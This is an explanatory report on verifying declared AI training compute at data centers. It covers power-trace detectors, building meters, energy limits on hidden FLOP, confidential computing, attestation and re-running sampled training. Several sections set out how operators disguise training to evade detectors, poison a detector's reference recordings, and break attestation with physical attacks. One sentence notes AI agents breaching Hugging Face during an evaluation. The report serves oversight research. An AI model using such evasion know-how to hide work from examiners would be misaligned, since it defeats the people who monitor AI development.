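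The 3.06% false-alarm rate is a share of legitimate jobs, which usually far outnumber undeclared training jobs, so even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 100 are undeclared training and 9,900 involve no training. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the program would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the 9,900. About three quarters of the 402 alarms would be false.

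The share of alarms that are false rises as cheating gets rarer. If only ten of the 10,000 jobs were undeclared training, the program would flag all ten or nearly all, along with about 306 innocent jobs, and 97% of the alarms would be false. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 62% of the runs were training, so false alarms were only a small share of the total.

The example treats a job as a single reading, but the error rates apply to 30-second stretches, and an hour-long job has 120 of them. If errors fell at random, an innocent hour-long job would set off three or four false alarms on average, and only about 2% of these jobs would set off none. An examiner who investigated every job with at least one flagged stretch would investigate nearly everyone. If she investigated only jobs in which most stretches looked like training, random errors would almost never mislead her. But the errors are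 probably not random, because a scientific program that resembles training for 30 seconds is likely to resemble it throughout its run. The rate of false alarms per job could therefore be much lower or much higher than 3%, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

The examiner can also choose the threshold for raising an alarm, since the program gives each stretch a probability of being training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept false alarms, and a cloud company to set a higher one to avoid accusing innocent customers. An alarm only tells the examiner where to look, like an alert from a bank's monitoring software. She would start by checking what the customer said the chips were for. In the example with 100 undeclared jobs, about ten innocent customers a day would have to explain themselves. An operator could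 manage that if a phone call usually settled the matter, but not if each case needed an engineer.

### A probe that the examiner owns

An examiner who does not trust the chips can measure their power use with her own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe detects the magnetic field of the current, so it needs no software on the chip and no help from whoever is running the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the H200 running 17 open language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI, at about ten million samples a second.

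They also used a random forest. It told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on language models that they had left out of the fitting. Always guessing "training" would have been right about 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so the probe may not need to be so fast.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the program on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip of the optimizer update raised detection under the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

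The added rule is an improvement, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote it after seeing the disguise it was meant to catch, so the range of 48% to 88% is a better guide to how the program would do against an unforeseen disguise. They also set the rule's sensitivity so that it would not flag any of their ordinary recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it added some false alarms.

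A program fitted to one study's recordings may not work on another's. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published programs to new recordings. The version they had fitted to disguised training labelled every recording of a chip reading prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The version they had fitted only to ordinary work made that mistake 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run completely. Both studies used the same type of probe on an H200 hosted by the same company, but they ran different language models and recorded with different sampling rates and filters. An examiner moving between data centers would probably meet bigger differences than these.

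With a probe, the examiner doesn't have to trust the operator's chips, but she does need access to the building. Someone has to install the probe, protect it from tampering and probably keep it running on site. If she fitted probes to only a few hundred of the invented operator's 10,000 chips, she would have to keep the operator from knowing which ones, or keep moving the probes.

External instruments can also detect activity that the chip's own counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters with a plug-in meter on one desktop computer. During ordinary AI jobs, the rest of the computer added about 70 to 80 watts to the chip's own consumption. Some of the disguises made the main processor work so hard that it added 180 to 230 watts, which only the plug-in meter recorded.

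### One meter for a whole data center

One meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install and guard than thousands of probes on chips. Its readings would blur together the details of each chip's work, but they should still show the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an examiner could detect that rhythm, using simulated data because operators do not share measurements of whole facilities.

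Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute power readings from a site where one job uses 90% of the AI load and eight small training jobs share the rest. The main job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half. The rhythm of a real training run's power use drifts, for example when chips overheat or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a frequency as it wanders. With the alarm level set to give 1% false alarms, this method caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide. A fixed-frequency test caught only 23% once there was moderate drift.

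The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter took one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Hourly readings are enough for checking an inventory, but they would not show the rhythm, and neither would a monthly electricity total.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading is too high to use directly, because a day has 288 readings and a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings into one running test, which raises an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at such a site.

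The researchers also tested the method against eight types of disguise. Against seven of them, it caught the training in at least three quarters of the five-minute readings, and usually in nearly all. The eighth, in its strongest form, hid the training in 73% of the readings. Over a full day, the running test still caught 87% of the 200 training runs disguised that way. For nearly all of the runs it missed, the evidence was not building up, so running the same test for longer would not have caught them. This disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made the training less effective. In one experiment, a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested whether the increase is as large for a leading model, and a developer who could afford to double its computing budget might accept it.

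Even a clear rhythm does not prove that a model is being trained. Large batches of inference and some scientific programs can also repeat the same steps in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controller on one chip produced a slow rhythm whenever the load varied. The method would also detect smaller training jobs, which an operator may have permission to run. Data centers may install batteries to even out their demand on the grid, and these could flatten the rhythm before it reaches the meter, so the examiner should measure power between any battery and the chips.

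The method found every undisguised run in which training made up a fifth of the site's AI load, the lowest share simulated. The customer who rents 2,048 of the invented operator's 10,000 chips has about that share. All of these results are predictions about real data centers. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real service.

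### Comparing the readings with declared work

An examiner could record what the operator's declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious, much as a bank flags a bakery whose deposits suddenly jump. A program that looks for training itself would have to recognize it in every form, including disguises that nobody has invented yet.

Kimpson tried this with a probe on one H200. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts and writing answers, plus periods when the chip sat idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of that work, with no examples of training, and ran it on a separate day of recordings. Those recordings contained 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among declared inference. Four were cut short at the end of a recording. The detector found the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That count includes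 47 episodes in which an alarm was already sounding when the training began.

The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip spent only 28 minutes of that time answering requests and was idle for the rest. The detector gave no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a time to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour while the chip is answering requests. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across the hypothetical operator's 10,000 chips, so a large site would need a much lower rate or a way of combining alarms.

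The method depends on the quality of the reference recording. If the examiner forgets to record some of the declared work, the detector flags that work as soon as it appears. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the alarm sounded 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the detector useless, but the examiner can tell at once that something is wrong.

The detector can also fail without giving any sign of it. It learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and uses another to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson found that unfamiliar work in the second set raises the threshold too far. In one such test, the detector missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms, and Kimpson warns that a lack of alarms is not evidence that a monitor works. Training that gets into either set can have the same effect, so an operator that trains a model while the examiner is recording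 could teach the detector to accept that training.

Kimpson therefore advises examiners to watch the recording being made and to repeat it over several days, because a detector whose alarm level was set from a short, single-day recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. They should also test the detector occasionally by running known training, much as they might send a made-up customer to an operator's sales staff. The detector that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, so one such test would have exposed the problem. But a detector that passes this test can still miss hidden training. When the recordings that set the alarm level included a small amount of training, the detector caught undisguised training almost every time but missed a hidden run entirely.

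An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Undeclared scientific work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, and an honest mistake in the declaration would also set it off. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a breach. The method would suit a laboratory that uses a cluster for one or two services. It would be much harder to apply to a cloud company, whose customers start new kinds of work every day, because the examiner would need a recording of each kind.

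### How much work ran

All of these experiments concern the kind of work. An examiner enforcing a limit on FLOP would also need to know the amount, which is much harder to infer from electricity use. The energy a chip uses is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the average energy per operation, plus an overhead for leakage, cooling and idle circuits. A power meter measures only the total. To calculate the number of operations, the examiner would have to know the energy per operation, which varies a great deal.

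Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used by individual operations on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The operation that used the least energy took 0.786 trillionths of a joule, and the one that used the most took 19.5, about 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from the number format, because arithmetic on long numbers takes more energy than arithmetic on short ones. The values being multiplied also changed the energy used by a factor of almost two, because some of them make fewer transistors switch. The chip's voltage affects energy use as well, but the researchers could not control it and relied on an estimate.

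Declaring the number format helps, but not enough. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI training, the energy per operation still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. An A100 drawing 300 watts for an hour uses 1.08 million joules, enough for 4.9 × 10^17 operations at the higher figure or 9.8 × 10^17 at the lower one. An operator that declared the smaller number of operations could have done nearly twice as many with the same meter reading.

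Kimpson and colleagues turned this uncertainty into a limit on hidden work. They express hidden work as a share of the operations that the machine could have done in the period, running flat out in the declared format. Two things restrict it. Hidden work has to be paid for out of the energy that the examiner cannot account for, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The most that could be hidden is the smaller of

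*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + *b*

and

(1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between *r*_low and *r*_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least *r*_hidden. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the overhead, and *γ* is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's format than in the declared work's.

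Their measurements give energies of 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, and *b* comes to about 0.26. The value of *γ* is 2, because an A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If declared work uses 42% of the machine, the first expression is 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the second is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. This is the worst case, because less declared work would leave less unexplained energy to draw on, and more would leave less time for anything else.

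In the worst case, a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure is above 1 because the hidden work can use the faster format. This upper limit probably overstates what an operator could hide, since it assumes that every quantity takes its most favorable value at the same time. It also uses the energy needed to multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. To see how much a real schedule could hide, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. They hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

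The limit falls if the examiner can check more, or is willing to assume more:

| What the examiner adds at each step | Most that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power reading and a verified number format | 1.16 |
| Re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost, at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Assumes the hidden work is one of two AI calculations with measured costs | 0.071 |
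| Assumes the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

The limit drops to 0.34 only if the examiner knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because speed and voltage change together. The examiner would have to read the chip's clock without trusting the operator, and Kimpson and colleagues say no available method can do this. Without that reading, re-running the work barely lowers the limit, which stays at about 1. The drop also depends on how similar the examiner's chips are to the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 trillionths of a joule per operation, in line with the small differences they found between A100s. If the difference were 0.2, which might happen with chips from another maker, the limit would be about 0.54.

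The last two steps are assumptions about the cheat. An examiner worried about secret AI work can reasonably assume that the hidden work consists of one of two measured AI calculations, but the power reading does not confirm it. The researchers describe the 0.059 figure as a case study, not a general limit. A less demanding assumption is that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as training a leading model very likely would. That alone reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66.

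Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the chip's own counter. An examiner would use an external meter, which would also include the energy used by cooling and power conversion. They have not worked out how the limit changes for a building with thousands of chips, where an operator can choose how to spread the declared work across them. The formula also assumes that the declared work actually ran, which an examiner would have to confirm by repeating some of it.

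If the same shares held for the invented operator, a lot of computation could still go undetected. Its 10,000 H200s could do at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. With power readings and a verified number format, the examiner could not rule out about 1.7 × 10^25 hidden 16-bit operations, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. With every check and assumption in the table, that amount would fall to about 1.5 × 10^24, but an operator that hid that much every month would pass the threshold in about seven months.

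## What confidential computing hides and what it can prove

Telemetry helps an examiner check on a customer because the operator controls the machine underneath the customer's software. Confidential computing removes much of that control. It keeps the operator's administrators out of a customer's running job, so they could not read it for an examiner even under a court order. The same hardware can also sign statements about the software it is running, which is a kind of evidence no operator's customer file contains.

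### How the protection works

Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a running program is harder to protect because a computer has to hold data in readable form while it calculates. Customers usually rent virtual machines, which a program called the hypervisor creates by dividing up a physical server. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every customer on that server.

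On servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 or newer B200 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes), confidential computing closes this gap in five steps:

1. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, creates a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it closes off a protected region of its own memory to everything outside the chip.
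3. The Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a temporary key. They encrypt everything that passes between processor and GPU, so the operator can copy the traffic but cannot read it.
4. The customer's checking program sends a random number that it will use only once. The processor and the GPU each return a signed report containing that number, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. The GPU's report covers its identity, mode and firmware. The processor's report includes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started from. This exchange is attestation.
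5. The checking program compares the reports with a list of expected values. If they match, a key server releases the key that unlocks the customer's model and data inside the protected machine.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the hypervisor cannot reach the temporary keys and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The last step, described in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, lets a customer send a valuable model to a data center it does not trust, because the file stays locked until the machine passes the check.

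However, a user can skip the attestation check. According to Nvidia (2025), the GPU's driver accepts no work until either the attestation software or the user sets a flag that marks the GPU as ready. A job can therefore run in confidential mode without anyone having verified the machine, so an examiner has to ask for the signed reports.

Outside experts also know only part of the design because much of Nvidia's software is proprietary. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) therefore reconstructs how the system works from experiments and incomplete documents.

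### What the operator still sees

An operator's contract usually forbids it to look at a customer's work. A confidential virtual machine enforces most of that promise in hardware, whereas customers using an ordinary one rely mainly on the contract.

| | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Operator could copy it from memory | Hidden, apart from a fingerprint if the customer shares it |
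| Data | Operator could copy it from memory | Hidden |
| Model weights (the parameters) | Operator could copy them from memory | Hidden, though the size of the encrypted file gives a hint |
| Memory | Amount allotted, and the contents | Amount allotted |
| Traffic volume | Amount, timing and addresses, plus any contents the customer has not encrypted | Amount, timing and addresses |
| Power | External meters and, usually, the chips' own readings | External meters |
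| Hours | Start, stop and number of chips | The same |
| Bill | Full record | The same |

When a customer turns on confidential mode, an examiner loses almost no information from contracts, invoices and network records, but a good deal from telemetry. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Each server also has a small separate computer for remote maintenance, and in this mode the GPU reports only the card's health to it.

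Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* divides the remaining readings into two groups. From outside the protected machine, the operator can see whether the GPU is healthy, which mode it is in, the state of its firmware, and how busy the server's processor, disks and network are. Throughput, response times and GPU utilization are reported from inside the machine. The company that supplies the model decides what its software reports, and the operator decides whether to collect it. The operator installs no Nvidia driver on the host, and Nvidia lists its standard monitoring program among the components for ordinary servers but not for confidential ones.

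Under confidential computing, telemetry loses its main advantage over declarations because the utilization figure comes from the customer's own software. A customer hiding a training run could supply software that reports a false figure.

Neither list mentions power, but the operator owns the cables and can still measure it. Confidential computing does not seem to disguise the load much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it left energy use unchanged, or slightly lower when the chips spent more time waiting. A probe clamped to the power cables should therefore still work, though an examiner might have to refit her detection program, because encryption lengthens the exchanges between chips and so changes the timing of training.

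### How much AI work runs this way

Confidential mode slows many jobs only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and then off. With well-configured software, it slowed inference by about 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. With poorly configured software, it slowed inference by 30% to 40%. The chips calculate as fast as before, and the delay comes from encrypting the instructions they receive and the data that moves between them. Sending one instruction to a GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so software that sends many small instructions slows down most.

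Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and they work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown. Nvidia, which has the same interest, claims that inference with confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed.

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud describes a confidential virtual machine with an AMD processor and one H100, and Google's describes one with an Intel processor and one H100. Nvidia lists Azure's hypervisor among those that support its protected mode for eight GPUs, but that doesn't establish that Microsoft rents out such machines.

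Amazon relies mainly on its own hardware, called Nitro, which Amazon says gives its staff no way to read a customer's memory. Nitro can also sign statements about the software a rented machine started from, but an examiner inspecting Amazon would be accepting Amazon's own signature. At Microsoft or Google, she would also have signatures from Nvidia and from Intel or AMD.

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and GPU confidential computing lags far behind that scale. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes that put eight GPUs into one protected machine, and Asad and Grunseid tested one of these modes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is therefore out of date in describing the technology as limited to one chip at a time. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes also list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly over the network, as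 incompatible with confidential mode. Large training runs normally depend on this feature. A developer could route the data through the servers' main processors instead, but this would be slower, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure by how much.

For now, a customer can use confidential computing to hide inference or a small training job much more easily than the very large runs that most proposals are about. That may change, because Nvidia has designed its newest chips, the Rubin generation, to extend confidential computing across a whole rack of GPUs.

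Reliable figures on the use of confidential computing are scarce. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles iPhone requests that need a larger model, as an adopter, but doesn't give the share of AI work that uses confidential computing. A 2025 survey by the research firm IDC for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, found that 18% of the organizations surveyed used it in production and 57% were testing it, for all kinds of work, not only AI. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation and 75% faced a shortage of skills that an examiner's office would also need.

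### A bank that cannot open its own files

Imagine a bank that lends against files it has agreed never to open. It knows each borrower's name, the amount and the payment dates, but nothing about the business. If an examiner ordered the bank to hand over a file, she couldn't read it either. She could still criticize the bank for lending without knowing the borrower's business, because it could lose its depositors' money. She could not say the same of a compute operator, which loses nothing by not knowing what a customer runs as long as the customer pays.

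Banks normally don't know what is in their customers' safe-deposit boxes, which usually open with two keys, one of them kept by the customer. Bank examiners accept this. They can check that the bank identified the renter, recorded each visit and kept its employees from opening boxes alone. The contents are not the bank's assets, so they cannot affect its capital ratio.

A company that rents out safe-deposit boxes can still be a criminal business. In March 2021 the FBI seized the contents of about 1,400 boxes at US Private Vaults, a Beverly Hills company that, unlike a bank, let customers remain anonymous. The company later pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, but its guilt did not entitle the government to search every customer's property. In January 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the agents' search of the boxes was unconstitutional.

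That division of responsibility would suit a compute operator fairly well, but computers differ from safe deposit boxes in ways that favor more scrutiny. Stolen jewelry does no further harm while it sits in a vault, whereas a cluster works on the customer's job as long as it is running. Police with a warrant can drill a box open, but if they unplug a confidential server and take it away, the temporary keys are lost and the stored files stay encrypted, so they have to get the key from the customer.

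A closer precedent is the correspondent account, which a foreign bank holds at a US bank to make payments for its own customers. The US bank sees the payments but may know little about the people behind them. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 bars US banks from holding these accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. It also lets the Treasury or the Justice Department demand a foreign bank's records about its account. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the demand in court, the US bank must close the account within ten business days of being told to. A similar rule for confidential computing could let customers hide their jobs from the operator but end their access to the machines if they refused to answer an examiner.

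### What a signed fingerprint shows about a training job

Suppose the drug company that rents 2,048 of the invented operator's H200s runs them in confidential mode and agrees to let an examiner check them. The chips sit in 256 servers of eight, and each server runs as one protected virtual machine. The examiner sends each virtual machine a fresh random number and receives signed reports from the CPUs in all 256 servers and from all 2,048 GPUs. The reports show that all 256 virtual machines started from software with the same fingerprint.

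A fingerprint, or hash, is a fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The drug company has given the examiner a copy of its software, so she calculates the fingerprint herself and finds that it matches.

| Question | What the reports show | What they leave open |
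|---|---|---|
| Are the chips genuine? | Nvidia made them, and they are in confidential mode | Which building they are in |
| Which software is running? | All 256 machines started from the copy she has | What that software loaded afterwards |
| How many machines are there? | 256 answered, which matches the invoice | Whether the customer rents others elsewhere |
| When did it run? | The machines were on when she sent the numbers | What they did on other days |
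| What data did it use? | Nothing, unless the software records it | Everything about the data |
| What is it for? | Nothing | The purpose |

The second row is the most troublesome because training software is general-purpose. The fingerprint might cover an operating system, a Python interpreter and a library for training models, while the job comes from a script and a settings file that load later. A few lines of settings determine the model's size, the length of training and the location of the data, so the same software image, with the same fingerprint, could train a small protein model or a language model using 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia also warns that settings passed in by the operator's scheduling software can be tampered with unless the customer seals them.

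The drug company can close much of this gap by putting the script and settings inside the image. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a setup with signed software, no remote login, no command shell and a policy on what may run. It also lists actions that must fail when tested, such as starting a modified image or a GPU outside confidential mode. An examiner could watch the customer change one byte of the image and see whether the key server withholds the key.

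Software fingerprints work well for a long training run or a finished model that answers users' requests, but poorly for research, where code changes many times a day and each change would need a new fingerprint. The fingerprint also describes the software at startup, and Nvidia notes that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the program itself. An intruder who exploits such a flaw can run other code without changing the fingerprint. AI agents add to the problem because they write and run code as they work. A fingerprint taken at the start of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation might have matched an approved program throughout the breach of Hugging Face.

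Attestation also leaves a log that an examiner can use. On clusters like those Nvidia describes, each entry records the software's fingerprint, the policy applied, the time, the decision to release a key and the reason for any refusal, but no customer data. The examiner could compare these entries with the invoice and ask about any machines the customer paid for that never appear in the log. But if the customer runs the key server, the log is the customer's own record, and the examiner should also ask for fresh attestation reports.

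### Proving one fact at a time

An examiner doesn't need to read the whole job if she can trust a small program that monitors it. She could read a short program and agree on it with the customer, who then runs it inside the protected machine alongside its own software. The program measures one thing, such as the amount of computing or the score on a safety test, and signs the result with a key that exists only inside that machine. The attestation report ties that key to the fingerprint of the program she read. She receives only the signed result, and the code, data and weights stay hidden.

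Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that customers might one day prove facts this way, but said that the method needed further research.

Researchers have since built working prototypes. In *Laminator*, Duddu and colleagues (2025) used protected hardware to sign statements about a model's training data, training process and behavior. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) ran standard safety tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 inside a protected machine. With this setup, an auditor can test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer the questions. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines attestation of the processor and the GPU. It builds on a platform that can attest individual programs instead of a whole virtual machine, which would give an examiner much less code to read.

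None of this is ready for a leading laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in April 2026 that proving facts about a job to a regulator still required research and development. Mathematically proving that a calculation was done correctly avoids the need for trusted hardware, but it is much slower. In a 2024 experiment by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step of a model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. Leading models are many thousands of times larger and train for many steps.

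Counting FLOP would be an especially useful application, because power readings give such a poor estimate of it. But confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, so the program would have to work out the total from the calculations it sends to the chips, and it would miss any calculations that bypassed it.

A signed fact can also be true and still mislead. A program might correctly certify that the training data contained none of the files on a list of dangerous material, when the customer had included those files with one word changed in each. A low score on a test of biological knowledge proves only how the model answered that day, and the developer could train it further the next morning. The examiner has to choose facts that are hard to make true in a misleading way, and tie each one to the fingerprint of the model that the developer later deploys.

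Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known attempt to make fingerprints meaningful to outsiders. Apple publishes the software for these servers and records the fingerprints in a public log, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears there. Security researchers can check whether the software does what Apple promises. A drug company or an AI laboratory is unlikely to publish its training code, but it might show the code to an examiner legally bound to keep it secret.

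### What physical access can undo

Attestation can be trusted only if the keys inside the chips stay secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys from protected machines on current Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel processors use one of these keys to sign attestation reports, so an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the protection of jobs on Nvidia GPUs. A few weeks earlier, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had broken protections on older types of server with a device that cost about $50.

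Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Nvidia takes a similar position in its documents. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode addresses basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. Nvidia advises keeping the servers in physically secure data centers.

Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controls the host software interfere with a protected machine. AMD issued patches. Attestation helps somewhat, because a report shows which firmware a machine is running, and an examiner can reject reports from machines without the patch.

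The risk from physical attacks depends on who has physical access to the servers. A hospital that rents a confidential machine from a large cloud company relies on that company not to tamper with the hardware, and the company has little reason to ruin its reputation for one customer's data. An examiner checking the hospital's job is also fairly safe from a forged report, since the hospital cannot touch the hardware and would need the cloud company's help to forge one.

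Attestation is weakest when a laboratory runs its own data center, because the laboratory has the servers, skilled engineers, plenty of time and perhaps a motive to tamper. This is also where an examiner would most like to rely on attestation, because she has no independent operator to ask. She would need to back it up with physical measures, such as seals on the servers, surprise visits and the cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for counted chips. She should also keep a list of the chip identities she found in each building, so that a report signed by a chip she had never seen would stand out.

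### Privacy and access

Customers have good reasons to want this protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur cite the European data protection regulation, the US law on medical records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires American banks to protect their customers' information. A bank that uses a rented model to review loan applications could reasonably ask for confidential mode. Foreign companies may fear that a US operator will pass their secrets to the US government. Confidential mode also reduces one of an examiner's main concerns, the theft of a dangerous model, because a dishonest employee of the operator can no longer simply copy the weights.

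Giving officials access to protected data creates its own risks. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys the government would have held in reserve, but dropped the idea after strong opposition. Security experts have argued ever since that a spare key kept for the authorities is also a target for thieves and other governments. An examiner with standing access to every large customer's memory would create a similar target.

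The people whom a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to the contract that keeps it secret. Confidential computing slows inference by only a few percent, which someone with a great deal to hide would readily accept. An operator that sells it is also less able to enforce its own rules, because it cannot look inside a job even when it has a specific and credible complaint.

The two best-documented investigations suggest that examiners would often lose less information to confidential computing than one might expect. Confidential mode would have changed little for Microsoft's reviewers, who never looked at the Israeli ministry's data. METR got the agents' reasoning from OpenAI itself. A customer can still see inside its own job, so an examiner with legal power over the customer can demand the records from it. She cannot do this if the customer is a shell company that has disappeared or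 is in a country that will not cooperate.

A reasonable compromise would be to offer confidential mode to anyone for small jobs. Above some amount of computing, it would be available only to identified customers who agree to send an examiner attestation reports and proofs of a few chosen facts. The hospital would notice no difference, but the drug company with 2,048 chips would have to meet these conditions. A customer might try to avoid the rule by splitting a large job among several accounts, but the records that Seferis and Fist use to detect this stay visible to operators in confidential mode.

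## Re-running a sample of the work

A signed fingerprint can show an examiner which software started on a customer's machines, but not what the software did next. To find out, she could have part of the job run again from the customer's records and check whether the result matches. This is the closest she can get at a data center to opening a loan file, because she tests one record in detail instead of relying on the operator's summary.

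### One job from record to replay

Suppose the drug company renting 2,048 of the invented operator's H200s for 90 days says it is training a protein-folding model and agrees to an examination.

1. The company keeps its training data in the order the chips used it, along with the settings and the seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. Every hour it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the half-trained model. Ninety days of training give 2,160 one-hour stretches.
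2. It calculates a fingerprint of each item and sends it to the examiner at once. She can't work out the data from the fingerprint, but the company can no longer change the data without her noticing.
3. After the job has finished, she draws 59 of the 2,160 stretches at random.
4. The company takes the records for those 59 hours to a facility that both sides trust. Technicians load the checkpoint from the start of each hour and repeat the training on the recorded data.
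5. They compare the result with the checkpoint that the company saved at the end of that hour. The examiner learns whether the two agree and whether the files match the fingerprints she holds.

If all 59 stretches agree, she can use the bank examiners' sampling formula to say with 95% confidence that the company misreported fewer than 5% of the hours. Replaying them takes 59/2,160, or 2.7%, of the computing the job took. A facility with 256 chips would need about 20 days if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

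Shorter stretches would reduce the computation needed for the replay, because the sample stays at 59 stretches however many there are in total. Half-hour stretches would halve the computation but need twice as many checkpoints. If a checkpoint takes up one terabyte, the hourly ones would fill about 80 large hard drives, which would cost little compared with 4.4 million chip-hours.

The company has to send the fingerprints before the examiner chooses her sample. Otherwise it could wait to learn which hours she wanted and prepare honest records for only those hours.

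### A design from 2023

Most of this procedure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which bases its approach on nuclear inspection. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Nuclear inspectors check that countries running reactors do not make weapons, and Shavit wanted governments to be able to check training runs, including those of rival governments, in a similar way.

The re-running step had already appeared in 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", a way for a developer to show that it owned a model by producing the model's training history. A checker would choose pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and accept the history if the results were close enough.

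Shavit added a way to tie the history to particular chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would take a fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later visit randomly chosen chips, read the fingerprints, and ask the owner for a training history that led to each one. An owner who had left a training run out of the records would have no such history for that run's fingerprints.

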